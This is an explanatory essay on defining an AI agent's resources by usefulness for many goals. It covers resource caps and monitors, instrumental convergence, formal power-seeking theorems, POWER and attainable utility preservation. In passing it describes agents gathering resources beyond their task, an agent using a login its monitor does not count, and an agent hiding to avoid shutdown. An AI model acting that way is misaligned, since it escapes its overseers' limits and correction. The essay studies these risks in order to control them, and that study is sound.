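# Defining an AI agent's resources by their usefulness instead of by a list

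## What problem is a functional definition of resources meant to solve?

In AI safety, a functional definition of resources includes anything that raises an agent's ability to achieve many different goals. A resource list instead names each kind of thing that counts, such as money, computing power and energy. The choice matters to anyone who wants to cap the resources an AI agent may hold or gain, because they must first define what the cap applies to.

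In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses its actions to pursue a goal. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, the computer scientist Ian Foster (2026) writes that a programmer largely fixes what an ordinary program does before it runs, whereas an agent works out what to do while it runs, from its goal, observations and memory. A developer who has read all the code may therefore still not know what the agent will do.

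### Why cap an agent's resources

A common worry is that developers will find it hard to be confident about an agent's final goals, meaning what it values for its own sake, before they put it to use. The philosopher Christian Tarsney describes this worry, without fully endorsing it, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). A cap on the agent's resources is attractive because it seems not to require knowing those goals. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, starts from the premise that any agent with goals needs resources, and infers that whoever controls the resources has leverage over what the agent does. Computing power is the clearest example. An agent with more of it can run more copies of itself and take more reasoning steps, and an agent with none stops, whatever its goals.

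*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) approaches the same idea by considering harm. An AI system that never tries to gain power can still do a lot of damage, but only as much as its existing power allows. A cap is meant to keep that limit in place for systems that would gain more power if they could.

A small goal doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop acquiring resources. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is less useful than the last, but the agent keeps acquiring resources if doing so has no downside for it and no other action has a higher expected value. Not every capable system will behave like this. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in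 *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that whether resources become valuable to a system in this way depends on the system and the constraints around it. Someone who caps a system's resources doesn't need to know whether it would behave this way.

### Two resource lists

A recent resource list comes from Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*. They open with an incident from late 2025, in which two agents in a four-agent research system fell into a loop of asking each other for clarification. The loop ran for eleven days and produced a bill of $47,000. Their remedy is a contract that gives an agent a separate budget for each of several resources. The example budgets are 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes), 50 calls to outside software, 10 rounds of work and $5.00 of external cost. Web searches and seconds of computing time can have budgets too,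 and a time limit covers the whole job. If *b*ᵢ is the budget for resource *i* and *c*ᵢ(*t*) is the amount the agent has consumed by time *t*, the contract requires

*c*ᵢ(*t*) ≤ *b*ᵢ for every *i*,

and a monitor outside the agent halts it when it breaks any one of these limits.

The list works well for its intended purpose. On 70 programming problems, agents under contract used an average of 3,461 tokens, compared with 34,606 for agents without one. They solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Enforcement is a little loose because the monitor can count the tokens used by a model call only after the call ends. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it, which is a far smaller failure than an eleven-day loop.

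The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave a much shorter and more abstract list in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007): space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work). Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopedia article on AI alignment, quotes the reasoning behind the list, which is that all computation and physical action require these four things, so an agent can accomplish almost any goal better with more of them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro applies this even to a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

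Only time appears on both lists. Ye and Tan chose items that an engineer can meter and that show up on a bill. Omohundro's list is complete in the sense that it covers what every physical process needs, but that doesn't help much in setting a cap. Suppose two identical computers run identical agents, but one computer has the password to a bank account in its memory. The computers occupy the same space, contain the same matter and draw almost exactly the same energy. A limit on space, matter and energy therefore treats the two agents alike, though the one with the password can do far more.

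### The completeness problem

The password also shows what can go wrong with the more practical list. Suppose an agent working under one of Ye and Tan's contracts reads a configuration file and finds a login for its employer's cloud computing account. Reading the file uses a few hundred tokens. No budget has an entry for logins, so the monitor records only a slightly higher token count, even though the agent can now reach servers and stored data that it couldn't before. The completeness problem is that a resource list may omit something the agent can use.

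Part of the trouble is that the contract counts consumption. Tokens and dollars run down as the agent spends them, but a login still works after repeated use, so even a budget line for logins would have nothing to subtract. The contract also lists the skills the agent may use. In Ye and Tan's example, a data-analysis agent may not call payment software even where it technically could. This restriction would block some uses of the login, but not those that go through a permitted tool such as a web browser, and the skill list is another list that somebody has to complete.

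Logins could be added to the list, as other authors have already done. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, identifies nine "capability surfaces", or kinds of resource that an agent may affect through its tools, including credentials, cloud infrastructure, code repositories, memory stores and physical machinery. *How to Count AIs* counts permission to pass through a gate as a resource. Carlsmith's examples range from money and energy to skilled labour and social influence. These are all sensible additions, and a careful engineer could merge them into one list.

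Someone would still have to write the merged list before the agent started work. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later text from Omohundro's website, predicts that such agents will look for more resources and develop new ways to use the ones they have, with solar and fusion energy as examples. Sunlight became a source of electricity only once somebody knew how to convert it. Bostrom notes more generally that a resource's value depends on its uses, which depend on the available technology. He adds that a very capable agent may pursue its aims in ways that do not readily occur to us, possibly by exploiting physical phenomena that nobody has discovered yet. Capping the listed items may make this more likely, because an agent that can't get more money or computing power has more to gain from finding a substitute.

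Ye and Tan's list is probably good enough for a program that reviews code for ten minutes in a sealed environment. Such a list works less well as the agent becomes more inventive and its environment more open, which is when people most want a cap on its resources.

### Defining a resource by what it does

Thomas Hobbes faced a similar choice in *Leviathan* (1651). In the chapter *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour and Worthiness*, he defines a man's power as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". He then lists riches, reputation, friends and good luck, among other things, but the list only illustrates the definition. Riches count because they are a means to something, and a favour owed by a neighbour would count for the same reason, though it is not on his list.

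Hobbes's formula fits one person and whatever that person wants. Someone capping the resources of an agent with unknown goals needs a version that holds across goals. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis provides the basis for one: some things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Arbital illustrates this with four imaginary agents. One makes paperclips, one makes diamonds, one wants to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible, and one wants a flourishing civilisation across many galaxies. All four can use matter and energy. Even the button-presser would want a fortress around the button and stored energy to maintain it.

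Carlsmith turns the same idea into a definition. Power, in a given environment, is roughly whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives. What helps depends on the environment, as one of Carlsmith's examples shows. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space containing movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams still learned to take control of the blocks and ramps, so Carlsmith calls these objects resources in that environment, though few people would think to include ramps in a general list of resources.

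These definitions are about power, which is a slightly broader term than "resource". Hobbes counts bodily strength and eloquence as power, and many writers on AI count an agent's intelligence and continued existence. Tarsney treats resources as one of several ways for an agent to gain power, alongside information and cognitive improvement. The part of power that matters for a cap is whatever an agent can gain or lose while it operates, but a functional definition alone does not distinguish that part from the rest.

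### The vocabulary of decisions

Researchers use terms from decision theory to say exactly what "helps an agent pursue an objective" means. A *state* is the situation an agent is in, including what it has. An *action* is something it can do there. A *policy* is a rule that specifies an action for everything the agent might observe. Following a policy leads to one of several possible outcomes, each with some probability. A *utility function*, written *u*, represents the agent's final goal by giving each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Tarsney uses numbers between 0 and 1.

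The *expected utility* of a policy π in a state *s* is the average of these numbers over the possible outcomes *o*, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(π, *s*) = Σ P(*o* | *s*, π) × *u*(*o*).

*Attainable utility* is the expected utility of the best policy available to the agent, that is, the largest value of EU(π, *s*) over all policies π. It measures how well an agent with a given goal could do from its current state *s*.

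Suppose an agent with five dollars has to obtain a certain dataset by this evening, with utility 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Buying from a cheap vendor works 60% of the time and searching the open web works 20% of the time, so these two policies have expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.2. The agent's attainable utility is the higher of the two, 0.6. Now suppose it gets a login to a research library where the download works 95% of the time. Its attainable utility rises to 0.95, although it has no more money, tokens or time than before. The functional definition counts the login as a resource because of this rise. The same login may not help an agent that has to book a flight, so the definition covers many goals.

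All this assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which Tarsney calls a substantive assumption. It restricts how the agent pursues its goal, but not what the goal is. Omohundro defends the assumption by arguing that agents that violate it can waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off. A self-improving system would have a reason to remove such flaws. Tarsney is sceptical that such arguments show that every highly optimised agent must maximise expected utility, but uses the assumption as a standard model of rational choice.

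### Four tests for a functional definition

A functional definition could be illuminating and still be no use for a cap. To support one, it has to pass four tests.

A functional definition of resources is meant to cover items that a list leaves out. Anyone can recognize in hindsight that a library login was a resource, but a cap on an agent's resources requires a definition that identifies the login before the agent uses it, and preferably before anyone has thought of it.

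A functional definition must also avoid circularity. If "resource" means whatever helps agents reach their goals, then the claim that agents with goals will find resources useful is true by definition and gives no information about any actual agent. Carlsmith's remark that power is useful "almost by definition" is open to this objection.

A functional definition also makes resources harder to measure. A monitor can count dollars, but attainable utility is a maximum over every policy open to the agent, including policies that nobody has considered. The dataset example had three policies and stipulated probabilities, whereas an agent with a web browser has more policies than anyone could write down. Two proposals, POWER and AUP, turn usefulness for many goals into a number, and the question for both is whether anyone can compute that number for a working system.

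Finally, the verdict should not depend on an arbitrary choice. Someone has to decide which goals to consider and how much weight to give each one. In the example, the login adds 0.35 to attainable utility for the dataset goal and nothing for the flight goal. With equal weights, the average gain is 0.175. If the flight goal gets nine tenths of the weight, the average gain is 0.035. A cap of 0.1 on the average gain would forbid the login under the first weighting and permit it under the second.

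## How does the first formal model of resource-seeking define a resource?

Omohundro and Bostrom argued in prose that agents with almost any final goal would acquire resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned the argument into a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. To prove theorems about resources, they had to define "resource", and their definition is partly functional and partly a list.

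### Regions, actions and the pool

The model divides the universe into *n* regions. At each time step, region *i* is in some state *s*ᵢ, and the agent chooses an action *a*ᵢ there. The region's next state, *T*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ), depends only on that action and the current state.

The set 𝓡 contains every resource in the model. At time *t* the agent has a pool *R*(*t*), which is a subset of 𝓡. It allocates each item in the pool to one region at a time or leaves it unallocated. The set of items it allocates to region *i*, written *R*ᵢ, determines the set of actions it can take there, *A*ᵢ(*R*ᵢ). The agent can always halt, even in a region to which it allocates nothing.

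Actions also change the pool. Let *N*ᵢ(*R*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ) be the set of resources that the agent gets back from region *i* after acting there. Its next pool consists of whatever it left unallocated, together with whatever it gets back:

*R*(*t*+1) = (*R*(*t*) − *R*₁ − … − *R*ₙ) ∪ *N*₁ ∪ … ∪ *N*ₙ.

This scheme can easily represent the cloud login that Ye and Tan's contract could not handle. The cloud account is a region where the agent can only halt unless it has the login, which lets it start a server. After starting one, the agent gets the login back and gains access to the server.

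The agent's final goal is a sum of separate utility functions, one for each region's final state: *U* = Σ *U*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ). A strategy specifies all the agent's actions and allocations from start to finish, and the agent picks the feasible strategy with the highest *U*. The model is deterministic, so attainable utility is the utility of the best feasible strategy.

### Cheap lunches and three theorems

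An action in region *i* is a *null action* if *N*ᵢ ⊆ *R*ᵢ, meaning the agent gets nothing out of the region that it didn't put in. An action *preserves resources* if *N*ᵢ ⊇ *R*ᵢ, meaning the agent gets back at least everything it put in. A *cheap lunch* is a series of resource-preserving actions in one region, at least one of which is not null. The agent may need some resources to start, but it ends up with those and more. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

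Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a cheap lunch, since they take energy to build and later return it. Their formal definition is stricter than the example because it requires each action to return what it used. Solar panels therefore qualify only if one time step is long enough to cover both building the panels and recovering the energy.

The theorems are about an agent that is *indifferent* to some region *i*, meaning that *U*ᵢ has the same value *u*ᵢ whatever state the region is in. A cheap lunch in region *i* is *compatible* with a strategy if it uses only resources that the strategy doesn't need in other regions.

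By Theorem 1, if the agent is indifferent to region *i*, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with some optimal strategy, then some optimal strategy has a non-null action in region *i*. The proof takes an optimal strategy that has only null actions in region *i* and replaces them with the cheap lunch. The agent's utility stays the same, because the cheap lunch returns all the resources it borrows, leaving the rest of the strategy unaffected, and the agent doesn't care what happens to region *i*. An indifferent agent may therefore take the resources, but it would do equally well by leaving them.

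Under the conditions of Theorem 2 it has to take them. Let *u* be the most utility the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from region *i*. Suppose that a compatible cheap lunch in region *i* would supply the resources for a plan *b* in the other regions, and that

*U*(*b*) > *u*.

Then every optimal strategy has a non-null action in region *i*. Eating the lunch and carrying out *b* yields *U*(*b*) + *u*ᵢ. A strategy with only null actions in region *i* gets nothing new from it, so the agent could have done the rest of that strategy without region *i*. Such a strategy therefore yields at most *u* + *u*ᵢ, which is less than *U*(*b*) + *u*ᵢ, so it isn't optimal. The agent acts in region *i* only because the region contains something that is useful elsewhere.

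Theorem 3 extends the result to an agent that cares about region *i* to a limited degree. Let Δ*u*ᵢ be the difference between the highest and lowest values of *U*ᵢ. If *U*(*b*) > *u* + Δ*u*ᵢ, the agent gains more elsewhere than it could lose in region *i*, and every optimal strategy again has a non-null action in that region.

These results are weaker than the claim in the paper's introduction that rational agents will tend to seize all available resources. A single non-null action, even a small one, is enough to satisfy the theorems. The theorems also require a "cheap lunch", so they don't apply if the people in a region can make an agent use more resources to take theirs than it gains. The agent may then do better by trading. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept this for machines that aren't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. For more powerful machines, they think cheap lunches would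 be plentiful, and point out that each square metre of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day.

### The Bit Universe

The paper's example, the Bit Universe, has regions made of *m* bits, each of which is 0, 1 or X (disordered). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. The agent gives each region a weight, and its goal is to maximise the weighted number of 1s.

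Suppose there are two regions of three bits each. Region *g* starts as 0 0 0 and has weight 1. Region *h* starts as 1 0 1 and has weight *w*, and the agent starts with no energy. If the agent leaves *h* alone, it can burn one bit in *g* and use the energy to change another to 1, so *u* = 1. If it burns all three bits in *h*, it can turn *g* into 1 1 1, which is worth 3. When *w* = 0, the agent is indifferent to *h*, so by Theorem 2 it must take something from *h*, and in fact it burns all three bits.

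With a positive weight, the most that *h* can matter is Δ*u*ₕ = 3*w*. Theorem 3 applies if 3 > 1 + 3*w*, that is, if *w* is below 2/3. The best strategies are these:

| Weight of *h* | Final state of *g* | Final state of *h* | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | 1 1 1 | X X X | 3 |
| between 1/2 and 1 | 1 1 X | 1 X 1 | 2 + 2*w* |
| above 1 | 1 X X | 1 1 1 | 1 + 3*w* |

The agent takes energy from *h* for every weight below 1, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. The agent changes *h* whatever the weight, because leaving *h* alone is worth at most 1 + 2*w*, which is always less than 2 + 2*w*.

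Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove in general that if at least *m* bits outside *h* start as 0, every optimal strategy for an indifferent agent burns all the bits in *h* or all but one. They then imagine that people live in *h* and have preferences about it. If those people want to keep the pattern 1 0 1, a higher weight on *h* won't help them, because the agent values only the number of 1s there.

### A functional role, but a fixed membership

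An item in this model matters only because of the actions it makes possible and the resources those actions return. Benson-Tilsen and Soares explain that an item can represent a technology rather than matter or energy, in which case having it lets the agent convert some resources into others. The means of space travel can also be an item, if the agent's actions have no effect in distant regions until it obtains and spends that item. They also sketch a way to include computing power, in which an agent can normally act only once every hundred steps but acts more often once it has the right resources. They admit that this last method is somewhat ad hoc.

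So a resource's role in the model is to unlock actions, but 𝓡 itself is a list. Whoever builds the model writes down this finite set before the agent acts, along with the actions that each combination of items unlocks. An item that unlocks no actions still belongs to 𝓡 if the modeller included it.

A useful thing can also fail to count as a resource. Suppose an agent unlocks an office door, and the modeller has treated the door as part of the region's state, not as an item in the pool. The agent's attainable utility may rise a lot because it can now get into the office, but its pool hasn't grown, so unlocking the door counts as a null action. If the modeller had put "access to the office" in 𝓡, the same act would count as acquiring a resource. The ramps in Carlsmith's hide-and-seek example could also be modelled either as part of the state or as resources.

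The model could support a definition based more fully on usefulness, in which an item in 𝓡 counts as a resource only if adding it to the pool raises attainable utility for many different utility functions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't use this test, and their proofs don't need it. It would remove useless items from the list, but it couldn't add items the modeller never thought of.

### When more resources never hurt

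Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that resources are never detrimental, because they can only give the agent more freedom of action. In their model this is easy to prove. Take any plan that the agent can carry out with its present pool, and add an item to the pool. The agent can leave the new item unallocated and carry out the same plan with the same result. If *V*ᵤ(*R*) is the attainable utility for an agent with utility function *U* and pool *R*, then

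*R* ⊆ *R*′ implies *V*ᵤ(*R*) ≤ *V*ᵤ(*R*′), for every *U*.

Tarsney uses the same principle in a more general framework, where adding options can't lower the expected utility of the best one. The principle also covers information, because an agent that learns something for free can always act as if it hadn't.

The principle holds as long as the agent's existing options stay open, keep their value and take no more to carry out than before. The model assumes all this. Unallocated items stay in the pool without penalty, and the pool's contents don't affect the regions. The agent also finds the best strategy without effort, however many strategies there are. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no real system could do that. A real agent might well choose worse after getting access to ten thousand more files, because it has to search them.

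Somebody usually has to store and guard a real resource, and getting one often means giving up another. Tarsney thinks that most choices, if not all, involve such trade-offs, and therefore that a real agent will rarely, if ever, choose between one set of options and a strictly larger one. If so, the principle is an idealisation, though perhaps a useful one.

It can also fail when other people respond to what an agent has. For example, an agent buying a dataset from a seller who can see its budget may well pay more if it has $100 than if it has $50. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022) describes a related group of models in game theory, in which players deliberately restrict their own actions before a game to make their threats credible. It distinguishes these from its own model, where a leader with limited power to commit may end up worse off than if she could choose not to commit at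 all.

Prediction creates a similar problem. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) discusses an agent that needs a lift into town and can only promise to pay on arrival. If it considers only what its actions cause, it will keep its money once there. A driver who can predict this won't give it a lift, so the agent would be better off without the option of keeping the money. An agent that follows functional decision theory treats the driver's prediction as depending on its own way of deciding, so it pays, and the extra option does no harm. Whether more options hurt an agent can therefore depend on how it makes decisions.

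An agent may also have reason to distrust its own later choices. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) studies agents that give too much weight to immediate costs and know that they will do so again. Removing some of their future options can help them. Even a larger final reward can raise the costs such an agent expects, because the reward may later tempt the agent to take a route it would otherwise have avoided. The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model doesn't have this problem, because it chooses its whole strategy at the start.

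Under a functional definition that allows for these cases, whether an item is a resource depends on the situation. The $100 budget is a resource if the seller can't see it, but may be a handicap if the seller can.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes a different criticism in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, arguing that the theorems do little to support the claim that AI agents will disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he were sure of getting away with it. Showing that something is useful is easier than showing that agents will pursue it, and much easier than showing that they will pursue it to the point of catastrophe.

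A functional definition of resources needs only the claim about usefulness. Thorstad doesn't think the model establishes even that claim for a wide variety of agents, because Theorems 1 and 2 cover only agents indifferent to a region. The inequality for *V*ᵤ partly answers this objection, since it holds for every utility function in the model, including those that give great weight to the region where people live. But it shows only that an extra item never lowers attainable utility, and whether the item raises it depends on the agent's goal.

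Thorstad also finds the result about indifferent agents unsurprising, since someone who doesn't care what happens to coffee beans will grind them up every morning. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that the theorems will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. They were replying to people who don't, such as the physicist Frank Tipler, who held that powerful agents would leave humanity alone because resources are abundant. Theorem 2 is a good reply to Tipler because it shows that abundance elsewhere doesn't protect a region if the agent could still do better by using what the region contains.

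The objection to Theorem 3 is harder to answer. Moving resources from one region to another is often reasonable, and governments do it all the time. A trade-off large enough to disempower humanity would be alarming, but Thorstad argues that nothing in the paper shows such trade-offs to be likely. This seems right, since the theorem assumes that the gain elsewhere exceeds Δ*u*ᵢ, and the model does not address how often it does.

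Thorstad adds that an agent's designers would choose the weights and could give the human region a high one, so that resources would flow into it. The table supports this, since above a weight of 1 the agent spends energy from *g* on *h*. The agent still changes 1 0 1 into 1 1 1, so a high weight helps the residents only if they and the agent want the same thing. As Thorstad points out, though, the theorems don't show that human and machine preferences will differ, which is an assumption in the Bit Universe.

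Some of Thorstad's suggested remedies would do less than they appear to, at least inside the model. One is to give the agent a bounded utility function, but every utility function in the model is already bounded because each region has finitely many states. A bound matters only if the agent can reach it without the extra resources, as it could if it wanted just a single 1 in region *g*. Another is to make the agent risk-averse, but the model contains no risk. A more promising idea is to estimate the probability that people would judge an action not to be morally catastrophic, and multiply the action's utility by that probability or its square.

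That would be a different kind of agent, which is Thorstad's complaint about the original. The original agent is clever enough to strip a universe of its resources, yet its values are a simple sum over regions. Because its utility depends only on how each region ends up, it can't have a rule against taking things without permission unless the final state includes a record of how it came about. Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't claim that every AI system must be like this. They recommend either not building powerful maximisers or giving them the right goals, and Bensinger (2015), in *From the MIRI Blog*, suggests designing agents that violate the model's assumptions. The two sides mostly disagree about how hard this would be.

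Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, discusses later theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, and leaves the case against Benson-Tilsen and Soares to a longer version of the paper. Turner and colleagues assign a reward to each state and show that, under most rearrangements of those rewards, an agent does better by keeping more options open. They only conjecture that agents will also accumulate resources, and Thorstad says this claim needs a separate argument.

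Thorstad's new objection is that we learn little about what an agent will do by rearranging its values. Someone who values helping an old lady at 1 and robbing her at −100 isn't likely to rob her just because swapping the numbers would make robbery attractive. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes doesn't make that person more likely to commit a crime either. This is a serious problem for predicting behaviour from a count of possible goals. It doesn't affect Theorem 2, which is about what an agent with one given utility function would do.

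Thorstad also imagines that designers replace an agent's "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of connected states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most rearrangements of the rewards favour going in. Thorstad concludes that either the danger has an easy fix or a sensible agent would see that all these states are much alike, in which case counting them proves little. A definition of resources that relied on such a count would likewise treat a login to a million empty folders as a valuable resource.

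## How can usefulness for many goals be turned into a number?

One can average over goals instead of counting outcomes, a method that made a login to a million empty folders look valuable. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines a measure called POWER, which is roughly how well an agent could do on average across a distribution of goals. Money raises POWER because it helps with many goals, and physical restraint lowers it. Thorstad criticises the paper's theorems, but one can use the measure without accepting them.

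### The formula for POWER

In the model, the agent moves from state to state, one step at a time. A reward function *r* represents a goal by giving each state a number, which the agent collects at every step it spends there. Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward one step away counts for γ times its size, a reward two steps away for γ² times its size, and so on. For goal *r*, the attainable utility from state *s* is therefore

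*V*ᵣ(*s*) = max E[*r*(*s*) + γ*r*(*s*₁) + γ²*r*(*s*₂) + …],

where the maximum is over policies, and *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the states the agent visits next. POWER averages this quantity, with two adjustments, over reward functions drawn from a goal distribution 𝒟:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*ᵣ(*s*) − *r*(*s*)].

POWER takes the maximum for each goal before averaging, so the agent can choose a different policy for each one. It therefore measures what the agent could achieve if it had each of these goals, and doesn't predict what the agent will do with the goal it has.

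Subtracting *r*(*s*) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change. The factor (1 − γ)/γ corrects for the size of the sum. An agent that gets a reward of 1 at every step has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. Without a correction, a more patient agent would therefore look more powerful in the same situation. Leaving out the present reward makes the total γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor gives 1. POWER is a weighted average of the reward per step, starting from the next step, so if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

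Turner and colleagues calculate POWER for some small environments, which we can picture as rooms. Suppose the reward for each room is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, independently of the other rooms. An agent locked in one room forever has a POWER of 1/2. If it can either stay where it is or move permanently to a second room, its POWER is 2/3, because the higher of two such numbers averages 2/3. If it can visit the second room but must come back after one step, its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is 0.65 when γ = 0.1 and 0.59 when γ = 0.9. The impatient agent (γ = 0.1) cares mainly about the next step, when it can be in either room, so being unable to stay in the second room matters less to it than to the patient agent (γ = 0.9).

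In 1979 the economist David Kreps proposed a similar idea, that people may prefer a larger menu because they don't yet know what they will want, as *Closure operators* (2022) recounts. Under his axioms, a menu's value is the sum, over a person's possible future tastes, of the value of the best item for each taste. The reward functions in POWER correspond to those tastes. Kreps infers the tastes from a person's choices between menus, but somebody has to choose the goal distribution for POWER, and the result depends heavily on that choice. Tarsney avoids it by comparing the ranges of probability distributions over outcomes that agents can bring about.

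### From POWER to a definition of a resource

POWER belongs to states, not to the things an agent has. To get a definition of a resource, one can compare two states that differ only in whether the agent has a particular item. If *s* is the agent's situation without item *x*, and *s* + *x* is the same situation with it, the marginal usefulness of *x* in *s* is

MU(*x*, *s*) = POWER(*s* + *x*) − POWER(*s*),

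and *x* is a resource in *s* if this number is above zero.

The definition doesn't list kinds of things. It also allows for handicaps, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model rules out. For example, if the seller can see the agent's $100 budget, the second $50 may have negative marginal usefulness.

Because marginal usefulness is an average, an item can be a resource even if it makes some goals harder to achieve. A security clearance opens up many jobs but may make it harder to travel abroad. Sienicki and Sienicki note more generally that greater POWER need not help with every objective.

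The comparison has to be between having an item and being unable to get it. Suppose a key hangs on a hook beside the agent, which can take it or put it back at any time. Taking the key hardly changes the agent's POWER, because its POWER already included everything it could do with the key. Measuring POWER just before and just after the agent takes the key would therefore make the key look almost useless. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. When γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01, however many doors the key opens. Turner (2022) adds in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that when γ reaches 1, an agent can't expect any action to increase its POWER.

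A more serious problem is that POWER assumes the agent follows the best policy for each goal, even if that policy types a correct password the agent has never learned. Turner and colleagues discuss the similar case of a lottery, where some policy picks the winning ticket but it seems wrong to say that the buyer has the power to win. They therefore define a second version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows about for each goal.

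In one of their examples, an agent can go left, where it can easily reach either of two final states, or right, where there are three. On the right, almost every action leads to the same final state. Each of the other two requires one specific action out of 10 to the power 10¹⁰, which the agent has practically no chance of finding by trial and error. If rewards are independent and uniform and the agent is very patient, ordinary POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. For an agent that doesn't know the two special actions, the figures are 2/3 and 1/2, so the left is higher.

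If the agent on the right gets a note naming both actions, the note has a marginal usefulness of 1/4 in the second version and zero in the first. The second version is clearly the better choice if the definition is meant to cover passwords and other information, but using that version requires knowing what the agent knows.

### Charging for any change in attainable utility

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses attainable utility for a different purpose. It aims to keep an agent that was given the wrong reward function from doing something irreversible before anyone can correct it. Its method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals alongside its main goal and reduces its reward whenever an action changes how well it could pursue the auxiliary goals.

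Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the attainable utility for auxiliary goal *i* if the agent takes action *a* now and then pursues that goal as well as possible. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty for action *a* is

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

The method then divides the penalty by Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅), the total attainable utility after doing nothing, so that the result doesn't depend on the units of the rewards. It multiplies the quotient by a number λ, which sets how cautious the agent is, and subtracts the product from the main reward.

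Suppose an agent whose main task is to write a summary could take the library login from the earlier example. It has three auxiliary goals. If it does nothing, its attainable utility is 0.6 for obtaining the dataset, 0.2 for booking a flight and 0.4 for checking a quotation. With the login, the figures are 0.95, 0.2 and 0.55. The penalty is 0.35 + 0 + 0.15 = 0.5, and dividing by the do-nothing total of 1.2 gives about 0.42. If λ = 0.6, taking the login reduces the agent's reward by 0.25. The agent will take the login only if that adds more than 0.25 to its reward for the summary.

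The formula needs auxiliary goals, an action that counts as doing nothing, and a way to estimate attainable utility, but no list of resources. It penalizes the agent for taking the login because the login changes what the agent could achieve, and it would penalize taking money or a useful tool for the same reason. In the paper's simple grid worlds, even randomly generated auxiliary goals were usually enough to make agents more careful.

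AUP doesn't define a resource either. It also penalizes the agent for losing the login, or for breaking a vase that one of the auxiliary goals involves. Penalizing losses makes sense because the designers may later want the agent to pursue a goal that needs what it lost. The reason for penalizing gains is less obvious, and Turner and colleagues explain it with the example of an agent that is about to be shut down. Hiding in the factory would increase the agent's attainable utility for almost every goal, so if only losses were penalized, it could hide without penalty.

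A penalty that counts changes in both directions can be large when average attainable utility stays the same. Suppose an agent exchanges the key to one archive for the key to another. Its attainable utility falls from 0.8 to 0.3 for a goal that needs the first archive, and rises from 0.3 to 0.8 for a goal that needs the second. The average stays at 0.55, yet the penalty before scaling is 1. Turner's dissertation states the general relation. For any two states *s* and *s*′,

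E|*V*ᵣ(*s*′) − *V*ᵣ(*s*)| ≥ |E[*V*ᵣ(*s*′)] − E[*V*ᵣ(*s*)]|.

If the designers draw the auxiliary goals at random from 𝒟, the AUP penalty estimates a quantity like the one on the left, while marginal usefulness comes from a difference of averages like the one on the right.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, place AUP in a family of measures with the form

Σ *w*ᵣ × *f*(*V*ᵣ(baseline) − *V*ᵣ(actual)),

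where *w*ᵣ is the weight of goal *r* and *f* decides how to treat gains and losses. In AUP, *f* is the absolute value. In an earlier method called relative reachability, *f* ignores gains, and each goal is simply to reach a particular state. If *f* just reverses the sign and the weights follow the goal distribution, the formula gives the change in average attainable utility. And if *f* keeps only the gains, it gives something closer to "resources acquired", with no deduction for what the agent gave up. Much of the disagreement between these measures thus comes down to one function and a set of weights.

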